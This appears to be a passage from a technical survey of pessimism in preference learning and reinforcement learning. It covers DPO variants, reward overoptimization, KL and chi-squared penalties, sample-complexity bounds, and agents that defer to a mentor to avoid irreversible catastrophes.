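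Another way to avoid the exponential factor is to also ask people how much better the preferred response is, since a large gap is then no harder to measure than a small one. For ratings with independent normal errors of variance V, Viano and colleagues prove a sample requirement proportional to R² + V instead of R²e^R. At R = 6 and V = 1, these expressions equal 37 and about 14,500, respectively. The reduction depends on accurate ratings, and the theorem assumes that their errors average out to zero.

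### A one-line change to DPO

A language model can produce so many different responses that almost none appears in the data twice, which makes it hard to compute a separate penalty for each. For small sets of responses, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) computes these penalties from the number of times people compared each pair. Subtracting a penalty κ from a response's reward multiplies its probability by exp(−κ/β) before rescaling. The penalties raised the average return in a simulated grid world from 0.570 to 0.609, but a related reweighting left accuracy at 58% in a small language-model test.

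A simpler approach changes the loss used in direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, DPO minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] ),

where π is the policy being trained, π_ref is the reference policy and σ is the logistic function. This is the negative log-likelihood of the answer under the Bradley–Terry model, with β log[π/π_ref] as the reward.

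*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2025) proposes a variant of DPO called χPO. It replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z is π/π_ref, and clips the difference between the two implied rewards to a fixed range. The added z corresponds to a chi-squared penalty on top of the usual KL penalty. The table gives the probability of response A under the best policy for each penalty when A's fitted reward is 1 higher than that of the only alternative and β is 0.1.

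| Share of A under the reference policy | KL penalty (DPO) | KL and chi-squared penalties (χPO) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.995% | 99.97% |
| 10% | 99.96% | 72% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 96% | 0.9% |

When the reference policy often gives A, the two penalties lead to nearly the same policy. When A is rare, its fitted reward is probably inaccurate, and only the chi-squared penalty keeps the policy from relying on that estimate.

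The chi-squared penalty fits the problem because it grows at least as fast as the error it has to cover. Let e be the typical error of the fitted reward on responses from the reference policy, and let C(π) be the average of π/π_ref over responses drawn from π. (This average is never larger than the maximum ratio used for coverage so far.) By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the error in the estimated value of π is at most e·√C(π). For any β, this is at most βC(π) + e²/(4β). Subtracting βC(π) from each policy's estimated value therefore cancels all but a constant part of the possible overestimate. The loss relative to any other policy π* is then at most

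2βC(π*) + e²/(2β),

which equals 2e·√C(π*) for the best β. Only the coverage of π* appears, as in the guarantees for pessimistic offline reinforcement learning. Since e falls as n^(-1/2), so do the loss and the best β.

A KL penalty grows too slowly for this argument. If a policy puts all its probability on a response that the reference policy gives once in a million draws, the error can be 1,000e. The KL penalty is then only 13.8β, while the chi-squared penalty is a million times β. Zhu and colleagues had presented the KL penalty, which is the usual penalty for leaving the reference policy, as a practical form of pessimism. Huang and colleagues show that it is too weak to give a guarantee that depends only on the coverage of one good policy.

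They ask whether *overoptimization*, in which true quality falls while the fitted reward keeps rising, comes from missing information or from the algorithm. Under the Bradley–Terry model, they attribute much of it to the algorithm, because χPO can do well with data that cover only one good policy. They also prove that no method can have such a guarantee for the corresponding equilibrium problem when preferences don't follow any reward function, for example when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

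The chi-squared penalty doesn't remove the factor that grows exponentially with the reward range R. Viano and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' analysis for a DPO guarantee whose sample requirement contains e^(4R). Their own bound, for a method that adds ratings, contains only e^R when the ratings are useless. At R = 6, the first factor is about 66 million times the second. Since the method's loss reduces to DPO's when the ratings are useless, most of the larger factor comes from the proof. Viano and colleagues also added a chi-squared term to their method to improve its coverage guarantee, but found that it could make training numerically unstable.

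### Caution when choosing among samples

Overoptimization can also occur without further training. *Best-of-N sampling* draws N responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest fitted reward. As N grows, it becomes more likely that one of them has a fitted reward that is far too high.

Suppose the true rewards of ordinary responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. One response in 1,000 is worthless, but the model scores it 2. Best-of-N returns a worthless response whenever it draws one.

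| Number of samples N | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 |

Huang and co-authors proposed inference-time pessimism in 2025 to address this problem. One way to implement it is to maximize the average fitted reward minus a chi-squared penalty, βC(π). The resulting policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by (r̂ − λ)/(2β), or by zero if this is negative, where r̂ is the fitted reward and λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities sum to one. The system can sample from this policy by drawing candidates from the reference policy and accepting each with probability proportional to its multiplier.

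With β = 0.015, λ is 0.76 and worthless responses make up about 4% of the output. The average true reward is 0.88, and the system draws about 41 candidates for each response it returns. A larger budget of candidates doesn't lower this average, because the penalty fixes the policy in advance. Best-of-N does better at N = 30, but choosing that N requires knowing how often the reward model fails. Choosing β poses a similar problem.

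### Prediction sets turned into reward sets

All these penalties depend on a bound or a tuning constant that may not reflect the actual error. *Conformal prediction* sets the width of its uncertainty sets from held-out data. *LatentCP-DPO* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to preferences. The method trains a pilot policy on some of the labelled comparisons and measures how improbable the actual answers to the rest are under that policy. It uses these values to set a limit on how improbable an answer can be and still be included in the prediction set for a new pair. The limit is chosen so that this set contains the person's answer with probability at least 1−γ. (This γ is a chosen error level, unrelated to the γ in Zhu and colleagues' bound.) The method then keeps every reward gap that would produce an answer in that set with probability at least 1 − γ/α. If the Bradley–Terry model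 is correct and the held-out pairs resemble the new one, the true gap lies outside the resulting reward set with probability at most α.

The final policy maximizes the lowest expected log-likelihood over the reward set. With γ = 0.05 and α = 0.2, a set that contains only "A is better" corresponds to a reward gap of at least 1.10. Training then pushes the policy's implied preference for A towards 75%, whereas DPO would push it towards 100% after someone chose A. If both answers remain plausible, training pushes the implied preference towards 50%.

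The upper bound on the method's loss includes a term of order d/n, where n is the number of prompts with unlabelled response pairs, not the number of human judgments. Another term reflects the width of the reward sets and doesn't vanish as n grows. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound for their own method that has a similar persistent term. Conformal sets predict a single person's answer, which stays uncertain even when the true preference probability is known exactly. The reward sets therefore don't shrink to a point when α and γ are fixed, and the method behaves more like a worst-case objective than a lower confidence bound.

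The measured benefits were modest. On a dataset of ranked responses, with an 8-billion-parameter model and three random seeds, the method's prediction sets were 2.78% smaller than DPO's at the same target reliability. Its pairwise accuracy was 66.6%, and DPO's was 66.5%. In simulations with known rewards, the loss levelled off above zero as the amount of unlabelled data grew. Replacing the conformal sets with the most cautious choice, the set of all possible ranking distributions, gave a larger loss at every sample size.

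### When the penalty is too wide

A penalty larger than the actual error delays improvements that the data already support. With a3 as the baseline, the pessimistic learner in the four-response example chooses a4 only when the penalty on a4 falls below a4's estimated advantage over a3, which is 0.1. Until then it stays with a3 and loses 0.1. The table shows when it would switch under different penalties, with the unspecified constant C set to 1 and δ set to 0.05.

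| Penalty on a4 | Comparisons needed before switching |
|---|---|
| Two standard errors | 1,600 |
| Zhu and colleagues' formula, as stated in their lemma | 216,000 |
| Zhu and colleagues' formula, as their proof supports | 50 million |

The last two penalties use the largest reward gap that the model allows, though a1 and a2 differ by only 0.1. The formula also covers every direction of the weights at once, which makes the penalties even larger. Both penalties shrink as n^(-1/2), so the rate alone doesn't show that one learner needs about 30,000 times as many comparisons as another.

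The chi-squared penalty holds down the probability of a rare response even when that response really is better. If A's advantage of 1 is real but the reference policy gives A only 0.1% of the time, χPO with β = 0.1 gains less than 0.01 in average reward, while DPO gains about 0.96. To gain more with χPO, the developer has to lower β, which is safe only if the data measure A's reward accurately.

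## Why a penalty for leaving the reference policy speeds up learning

The KL penalty used in most RLHF protects less against errors in the fitted reward than a chi-squared penalty does, but it greatly reduces the loss that small errors cause. With a fixed KL weight β, the learner's loss can fall as 1/n instead of n^(-1/2), where n is the number of samples. This loss is the shortfall in the penalized objective (average reward minus the KL penalty), not in reward alone.

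### From a reward error to a loss

Suppose the reference policy gives responses A and B equally often, and A's reward is higher by e/2. The data happen to be misleading, so the learner believes that B's reward is higher by e/2. Its error in the reward gap is e. Without a penalty, it always gives B and loses e/2. With one, the best policy gives A with probability σ(e/(2β)), the learner gives B with that same probability, and the loss is

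(e/2) · tanh( e/(4β) ).

The function tanh(z) is close to z when z is small and close to 1 when z is large.

| Error in the reward gap | Loss without a penalty | Loss with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.39 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.0079 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.0020 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

In the lower rows, halving the error cuts the loss to a quarter. Both policies give each response about half the time, so it hardly matters which response the learner ranks higher. The usual n^(-1/2) lower bound depends on such near-ties.

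The same thing happens with any number of responses. Let F(r) be the highest value the penalized objective can reach when the reward is r. It equals

F(r) = β · log E_ref[ exp(r/β) ],

where the average is over responses from the reference policy. If the reward of one response rises slightly, F rises in proportion to how often the best policy gives that response, so the best policy is the slope of F. Now suppose the learner fits a reward r̂ and uses the policy that is best for r̂. Under the true reward, that policy is worth F(r̂) plus the average of r − r̂ over its responses. This is the height at r of the tangent to F at r̂, so the loss is the gap between F and its tangent. For a smooth function that gap is a second-order term, and here it is

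loss = Var(r̂ − r) / (2β),

where the variance is over responses from some policy between the learner's and the best one. A reward error of typical size e therefore costs at most about e²/(2β). Squared errors in a fitted reward fall as 1/n, and the loss falls with them.

Without a penalty, F(r) is the highest reward of any response. This function has a kink wherever two responses tie for the highest, and near a kink an error of size e in r can cause a loss of order e.

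*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024) gave the first guarantee that order 1/ε samples are enough for one-step problems with this objective. It also proved that every method needs at least order 1/(βε) samples when ε is small.

### The sample requirement for one-step problems

In May 2026, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settled the requirement for a fixed log of scores from the reference policy. With K prompt-response pairs, it is

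KC* / ( ε · max(ε, β) ),

up to logarithmic factors, where C* measures how well the log covers the best penalized policy. The table uses one prompt with ten responses, C* = 5 and β = 0.1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Target loss ε | Scores needed | KC*/ε², for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 50,000,000 |

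At ε = 0.01, the penalty lets the learner tolerate a reward error of about √(βε), or 0.032, instead of 0.01. Because the tolerable error is about three times as large, the learner needs only a tenth of the data.

The saving disappears once ε exceeds β. The loss is at most order e whatever the penalty, so the bound e²/β helps only when e is below β. A learner that accepts a loss above β can stop while its reward errors are still above β. At that scale, the penalty is too weak to stop the policy from nearly always giving whichever of two responses has the higher fitted reward. With β = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the requirement is therefore back at 500,000.

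The number of responses matters because the best penalized policy gives every response some probability. In the hard problem that Ji and colleagues use for small ε, many responses have rewards slightly above or below one half, and each one the learner misjudges makes its policy slightly worse.

When ε is larger than β, the bound has a factor of K that the ordinary offline bound for one prompt, C*/ε², lacks, because C* means something different here. Suppose the reference policy gives 30 responses equally often and ten of them tie for best. Without a penalty, a policy that always gives one of the ten is optimal, and its C* is 30. Even a tiny KL penalty makes the best policy spread over all ten, which lowers C* to 3. The learning problem is about equally hard in both cases, so a formula that uses the smaller C* needs the extra factor.

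### What pessimism adds

The loss formula takes the variance over a policy that lies partway towards the learner's own. If the learner overestimates the value of a rare response, that policy gives the response often, so the formula puts a lot of weight on an error that the data can't correct.

Suppose a response makes up 0.1% of the reference policy's output and has the same true reward as all the others. With β = 0.1, a learner that overestimates its reward by 0.5 raises its probability to 13% and loses 0.051, while one that underestimates it by 0.5 almost stops giving the response and loses only 0.0001, about 500 times less. A KL penalty alone therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization when the data cover only one good policy, as Huang and colleagues argued when they proposed χPO.

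A pessimistic estimate makes nearly all the errors underestimates, which cause less loss than overestimates. In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) subtract a confidence margin from each fitted reward, so that with high probability r̂ is at most r everywhere. Moving from the best policy towards the learner's then shifts probability away from the responses with the largest errors. The average squared error is therefore highest under the best policy, and the loss is at most that average divided by β.

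A response that the reference policy gives with probability π_ref appears about n·π_ref times in the log, so the squared margin is of order 1/(n·π_ref). Averaging over the best policy π* gives the sum of π*/(n·π_ref) over all responses, which is at most KC*/n. Dividing by β gives KC*/(βn), the fast half of Ji and colleagues' bound.

Earlier work either reached the 1/ε rate by requiring the log to cover every policy the learner might consider, or required coverage of just one policy but had a 1/ε² rate. Zhao and colleagues were the first to reach the 1/ε rate with coverage of a single policy. Their lower bound also shows that the factor C* is unavoidable. For one prompt with K responses, though, their guarantee grew as K² while their lower bound didn't grow with K. Ji and colleagues closed this gap by using a smaller margin for each response to tighten the guarantee and a harder set of problems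 to raise the lower bound.

These results are for numerical scores, but Zhao and colleagues extend their method to comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, with rewards between 0 and 1. That range is narrow enough to avoid most of the difficulty with near-certain answers.

### Fast rates without pessimism

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can skip the deduction and still reach the 1/ε rate from comparisons. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal gives each response between e^(-1/β) and e^(1/β) times as often as the reference policy does. A log that covers the reference policy therefore covers all these candidates, with coverage at most e^(1/β) times worse.

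That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The sample requirement for Bradley–Terry comparisons contains its square, which is 485 million at β = 0.1. The analysis also covers preferences that don't follow any reward function, for which the previous guarantee was of order 1/ε². The new guarantee contains e^(8/β), which is about 10^35 at β = 0.1, so its faster rate would help only when ε is extremely small.

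In simulations by Wu and colleagues, the learner without a confidence adjustment did almost as well as ones that added an optimistic bonus. But they ran these tests at β = 1, where the exponential factor is small, and the learners collected new comparisons during training, so we can infer little from the results about learning from a fixed log at β = 0.1. They also don't give a lower bound showing that the exponential factor is necessary, so part of it may be an artifact of the proof.

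The plain estimate clearly fails, however, on a problem described in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (Liu, 2026), in which a single decision leads to permanent success or failure. With a discount factor of 0.99, success is worth 99. Half the time, the reference policy takes the main action, which succeeds with probability 3/4. The rest of the time, it takes one of 2,000 rare actions, each of which succeeds with probability 1/2.

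A log of 200,000 transitions contains about 2,000 decisions, and about 1,000 of them use a rare action. Around 300 rare actions appear exactly once and succeed. The plain estimate is 99 for each of these and about 74 for the main action. With β = 2.8, the resulting policy gives nearly all its probability to the lucky actions, whose true value is 49.5. Liu proves an expected loss of at least 8.9 here, and the actual loss is closer to 30. The log covers the best policy well, and the guaranteed bound on the pessimistic estimate's loss goes to zero as such logs grow.

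Under Liu's theorem, the failure can persist up to sample sizes that grow exponentially in 1/β, but only if the number of rare actions grows at the same pace. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether the plain estimate needs exponentially many samples when there are few actions.

### Other penalties

With a chi-squared penalty, the coverage factor disappears. Zhao and colleagues prove that about 1/(βε) samples are enough, apart from a factor for the complexity of the reward class, and that the learner needs no pessimistic deduction. The loss is at most a constant times the average squared reward error on the reference policy's own responses, divided by β, and the log measures that error directly. In the rare-response example, a chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1 would let the overestimate raise the response's probability only from 0.1% to 0.6%, at a loss of about 0.001.

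The learner needs so little data because it only has to find the best penalized policy. The penalty keeps that policy close to the reference policy, so the learner needs to learn little about rare responses.

Some training methods swap the arguments of the KL divergence, which penalizes a policy for neglecting responses that the reference policy gives. With two responses equally common under the reference policy, a reward gap of 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy under this *forward* KL penalty gives the worse response 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.005% under the usual penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proved the first 1/ε guarantee for this objective, again using a pessimistic estimate. The guarantee requires about KC*²/(βε) samples, while the known lower bound is K/(βε),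 so the two differ by a factor of 25 when C* = 5. A better algorithm, a better proof or a stronger lower bound could close this gap.

### Tasks with several steps

The fast rate carries over to tasks with several steps, though the results are less complete. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assumes a simulator and finds a requirement of

KH³ / ( ε · max(ε, β) )

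samples, where K is now the number of state-action pairs and H is the effective horizon. A matching lower bound holds as long as ε isn't too large. At H = 100, ε = 1 and β = 10, this is 100,000 samples per pair, compared with a million for the ordinary problem. The plain estimate achieves it, because a simulator can sample every action equally often and so leaves no rarely seen actions to overestimate.

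Pessimism matters again when learning from a fixed log. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, October 2026) analyses Q-learning with and without a pessimistic deduction, for episodes of H steps. Without the deduction, the data requirement is of order 1/ε but contains the factor e^(H(H+1)/β). For ten steps, this factor is about 60,000 at β = 10 and 3.6 billion at β = 5. The deduction removes the exponential factor and leaves a requirement of order H⁷KC*/(βε). The paper gives no lower bounds, so the exponential factor may come from the proof rather than from the algorithm itself.

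A month later, Liu's paper on offline data lowered the exponent on the horizon H. It proves that every method needs at least about KC*H³/(ε · max(ε, β)) samples on some problems when ε is small. A pessimistic method matches this bound, up to logarithms, if β is at least 1.4H and the distribution of logged state-action pairs is fixed in advance. A penalty this strong keeps the best policy's probability for each action to at most about twice the reference policy's. For weaker penalties, the general guarantee contains H⁴, and the method reaches H³ only with enough logged data. Liu's proof stops working slightly below 1.4H, and it is not known whether weaker penalties actually require the extra factor of H.

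Logs produced by the reference policy can also contain too few of the events that the best policy makes likely. If the environment is deterministic and episodes last H steps, any sequence of events is at most e^(H/β) times as likely under the best policy as under the reference policy. Random transitions remove that limit, because the best policy's small advantage at each step can compound along a long chain. Liu shows that coverage still can't get arbitrarily bad, since an event with probability p under the best policy has probability at least about p^(1 + 6H/β) under the reference policy, up to a constant that depends on H/β.

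This is enough to learn without assuming anything about coverage, but the guaranteed sample size can grow much faster than 1/ε. At H = 100 and β = 200, it grows as the fourth power of 1/ε, while the lower bound grows as about the 1.07th power. Liu says the extra factor in the lower bound becomes large only when H/ε is above about ten million. For less extreme accuracy, nobody yet knows whether logs from the reference policy require more data than other logs with constant coverage.

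### The best penalized policy can still be poor

These rates all measure progress towards the best penalized policy, so they don't contradict the lower bound of order 1/ε² for finding a policy whose true reward is within ε of the highest possible.

Even the reward of the learned policy doesn't converge at the faster rate. Suppose A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's, the reference policy gives both equally often, and β = 0.1. The best penalized policy gives A 73% of the time. A learner that underestimates the gap by 0.02 gives A 69% of the time, which lowers its average reward by 0.0041 but its penalized objective by only 0.0004, because a smaller KL penalty makes up for most of the lost reward. For someone who cares only about reward, the smaller penalty doesn't help, and the effect of the error is proportional to e rather than e².

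A developer could try to use the penalty only to learn faster, setting β small enough that the best penalized policy is also nearly the best overall. If the reference policy gives 1,000 responses equally often, the best penalized policy can fall short of the highest reward by up to about β·log(1000), or 6.9β. Keeping this gap below 0.01 requires β to be at most 0.0014. That is smaller than ε, so the number of samples needed returns to order 1/ε². Liu points out that the same is true for tasks with several steps.

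A large β has the opposite problem. Suppose one response has a reward 0.3 higher than all the others, but the reference policy gives it once in 1,000 draws. With β = 0.1, the best penalized policy gives it 2% of the time, so its average reward is 0.29 below what is possible. More feedback can't change this, because the policy is already optimal for its objective. With a strong enough penalty, the learner needs no feedback at all. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy is, by the variance formula, within 1/(8β) of the best penalized policy, which is a loss of at most 0.01 at β = 12.5.

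## Agents that ask for help when the worst case is bad

The learners in the previous sections used data they already had or, at most, chose which examples to collect next. An agent that acts while it learns can also hand a decision to a supervisor when the worst case looks bad. Each request takes up the supervisor's time, so the burden of pessimism now includes the number of requests.

When mistakes are permanent, an agent needs some outside help or prior knowledge to avoid them. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent faces two actions it has never tried, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Any rule for choosing between them fails in one of the two possible worlds, and no later data can repair the mistake. The agent can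 avoid it with a single request to someone who knows which action is the good one.

### An agent that keeps several models of the world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that uses a worst-case rule and can ask a mentor for help. The agent starts with a list of world models and a degree of belief in each, which it updates by Bayes' rule. At every step it selects models, starting with the one it believes most, until they hold more than a share b of its total belief. It scores each policy by its value under whichever selected model is worst for that policy, and prefers the policy with the highest score.

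To decide whether to defer to the mentor, the agent samples one world model and one mentor model from its beliefs and computes the value that mentor would achieve in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if this value exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

Suppose the agent runs a machine at normal or high speed and has three models. The last two columns give the daily reward for always using each speed.

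| Model | Belief | Normal speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 26% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 4% | 0.5 | 0, because the machine breaks at once |

An agent that maximized average reward would choose high speed, which is worth 0.79 on average. With b = 0.95, the pessimistic agent also chooses high speed. It assigns 96% probability to the first two models, so it ignores the third, and high speed is worth at least 0.6 in both of the models it considers. With b = 0.97, it has to include the third model, which lowers the worst-case value of high speed to 0, so the agent stays at normal speed.

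Suppose this more cautious agent assigns equal probability to the mentor always using normal speed and always using high speed. If the random amount is uniform between 0 and 2, the agent asks for help with probability 7.7% each day, so it first asks after about 13 days on average. If the mentor then uses high speed and the reward is 0.9, only model 1 remains, and the agent stops asking and always uses high speed. If the mentor uses normal speed, the agent also stops asking, but its reward stays at 0.5 forever.

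### What Cohen and Hutter prove

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's true policy, and that true rewards never fall to zero. Under these assumptions, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to the mentor's or exceeds it. In one example where the agent does better, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, and the agent learns to favour the better action however pessimistic it is.

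This comparison starts from whatever situation the agent is in. An agent that has already wrecked its machine can satisfy it, because the mentor could do no better from there. Protection against such damage comes from a separate theorem about unprecedented events. It bounds the probability that the agent itself ever causes a given event for the first time by

(1 − b) / w,

where w is the agent's initial belief in a copy of the true world in which the event ends all reward. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it. They do need a class of models that contains this copy, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every model that a program can run within certain limits on time and memory.

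In the machine example, if model 1 is true, then model 3 is that copy and w is 0.04. The bound is 75% at b = 0.97, although the agent never tries high speed first at that setting. To bring the bound down to 1%, b has to be 0.9996. If w were one in a million, b would have to be 0.99999999 for the same bound. Watching the mentor run the machine at normal speed doesn't rule out model 3, because models 1 and 3 predict the same results there. The agent's worst-case value is a pessimistic estimate of ordinary expected reward, like the estimates from fixed logs, but the agent's uncertainty about actions nobody tries doesn't shrink.

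The probability of deferring tends to zero, but Cohen and Hutter give no bound on the number of requests. Over a million steps, a probability of 1/√t at step t produces about 2,000 requests, while 1/log t produces about 79,000, although both tend to zero. The number of requests also depends on how many models each answer rules out. With 1,024 equally likely models, finding the right one takes ten answers if each rules out half of those remaining, but may take 1,023 if each rules out only one.

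### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, count the agent's requests for help. In their model, the agent sees an input at each of T steps and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of causing catastrophe, and the agent never observes that probability. *Regret* here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe for all T steps minus the agent's.

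The agent can learn from the mentor's answers because of an assumption called *local generalization*. The assumption is that using the mentor's action for one input on another input raises the risk by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. Even so, the task is impossible in general, because if the number of requests grows more slowly than T, the worst-case regret tends to 1. In that worst case, the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

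The proof divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections. Each section has its own safe action, and the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. With 10,000 sections and L = 1, a wrong action adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000. But an agent that makes 1,000 requests over a million steps has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it acts wrongly about 450,000 times. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000.

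A guarantee becomes possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent keeps weights on the policies in this class and asks the mentor for help at random times to update them. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. The agent rarely makes mistakes because of the random requests, and the distance rule limits how bad each mistake can be.

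The estimates here assume inputs on a line, L = 1 and a million steps, and leave out constants and logarithms. With the follow-up paper's settings for this method, the agent makes about 32,000 random requests and acts against the mentor's policy about 32 times. The distance limit is 0.001, so these mistakes add at most about 0.03 to the probability of catastrophe. Unfamiliar inputs lead to only about 1,000 more requests. The 2024 paper's settings would lower the added risk to 0.01 but require about 100,000 requests.

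### Mistakes that can't be undone

Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn high reward in an environment with irreversible changes and no restarts. The follow-up shows that it can, under similar assumptions. Regret is now the mentor's total reward minus the agent's when both start from the same situation and each follows its own path. An agent that enters Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven therefore adds to its regret at every later step.

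The proof uses the earlier result on catastrophes. If the agent's mistakes have at most a 3% chance of diverting it from the mentor's path, it loses at most about 3% of the total reward, even if every diversion is irreversible. With n-dimensional inputs, regret and the number of requests for help both grow as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. This is slower than time, but only slightly when n is large. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors.

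| Dimensions n | Requests in a million steps | Steps until requests average one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 5 | 316,000 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 534,000 | 10²² |

Plaut and colleagues attribute this growth to the number of requests needed to cover an n-dimensional space, and suggest that an initial dataset could replace many of those requests. They don't prove that every method needs this many. Their agent also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which is hard when the inputs are images or text.

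According to their survey of earlier work, two 2019 papers, one by Maillard and colleagues and one by Kosoy, proved regret bounds for agents with outside help when the number of possible situations is finite. Those bounds grow in proportion to that number, so they are of little use when almost every situation is new.

### Supervisors and fallback policies

All these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. Cohen and Hutter's theorem about unprecedented events makes an exception for events that the mentor causes, and Plaut and colleagues measure regret against what the mentor would have done. Suppose the mentor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step. Over a million steps, the mentor's chance of avoiding one is about 1 in 22,000, so an agent with zero regret would still almost certainly cause a catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not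 to build an application if no mentor for it is almost always safe.

Kosoy's 2019 result shows that the agent can approach the best possible reward even if the mentor isn't especially good, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. In the machine example, a mentor who occasionally used high speed would be enough.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces the mentor with a cautious policy that developers prepare from old data or a simulator. Its method, SOOPER, sets a limit on the harm in each episode. Before each action, it adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm from taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. With a limit of 10 and harm so far of 6, the agent may take an action whose estimate is 3 but not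 one whose estimate is 5.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The guarantee requires a cautious policy that is safe under every model plausible at the start, and it requires the true environment to be one of those models. Falling back on the cautious policy takes none of a supervisor's time, but someone has to establish beforehand that it is safe.

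### When the truth is not among the models

Suppose the machine in the earlier example really earns 0.9 a day at high speed but breaks on the tenth day. After the mentor uses high speed once, the agent puts all its belief in model 1 and breaks the machine nine days later. Raising b makes no difference, because none of the three models predicts the failure. Cohen and Hutter address this with a class of models large enough to include every world a computer could simulate, but nobody can compute the agent's beliefs over such a class.

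Another approach is to use models that only partly specify the outcome probabilities. A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, and a set-valued model assigns a credal set to each action. Nature may choose a different distribution from the set every time, even in response to the agent's past actions. A model in which high speed earns anything from 0 to 0.9 a day is correct for the machine that breaks on the tenth day. But high speed is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent's target is the 0.5 a day that normal speed guarantees.

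*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) gives an example with traffic lights. Residents make a fixed average number of trips, but nobody can predict how many of those trips are to the beach and how many are to the cinema. If beach drivers would wait 20 seconds on average and cinema drivers 30, the worst case is that everyone drives to the cinema. The learner has to estimate the total number of trips but not how they divide. The objective is worst-case because the division stays uncertain even when the learner knows the total exactly.

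### Regret with set-valued beliefs

Kosoy's setting is a *bandit* problem, in which the learner chooses an action in each of T rounds and its choice doesn't affect later rounds, so the guarantees don't cover irreversible mistakes. Regret is T times the best worst-case value under the true set-valued model, minus the reward the learner earns.

In an ordinary bandit problem with K actions, the best achievable regret over T rounds is of order √(KT). If expected reward is a linear function of D features, it is of order D√T, up to logarithms. Kosoy proves that regret also grows as √T for linear set-valued models, again up to logarithms. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that no method can improve on this growth, because ordinary linear bandits are a special case. Average regret per round therefore falls as T^(-1/2) whether the objective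 is expected or worst-case reward.

Pessimism increases the regret bound through the factors that multiply √T. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lowered one of them. The factors are Z, the number of parameters that describe a model; W, the number of linear constraints the model puts on average outcomes; R, a measure of the size of the parameters; and the *sine*, which measures the angle at which the constraints meet the boundary of the possible outcomes. At a shallow angle, a small error in the constraints can greatly change which outcomes they allow. If the sine is 0.1, a point that satisfies the constraints but lies 0.01 outside the possible outcomes can be 0.1 away from the nearest possible outcome that satisfies them.

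The table uses Z = D = 10, W = 4, R = 2 and a sine of 0.1, and leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Bound | Regret after T rounds | Rounds for an average regret of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear bandit | D√T | 1 million |
| Kosoy | Z²(1/sine + 1)R√(WT) | 190 billion |
| Appel and Kosoy | Z(1/sine + 1)R√(WT) | 1.9 billion |

The newer bound grows with Z just as the ordinary one grows with D, so the problem doesn't require the square on Z. The sine, R and W account for the remaining factor of about 1,900. Kosoy proves lower bounds for some special cases, but Appel and Kosoy say their own general upper and lower bounds don't match, so part of this factor may also be avoidable.

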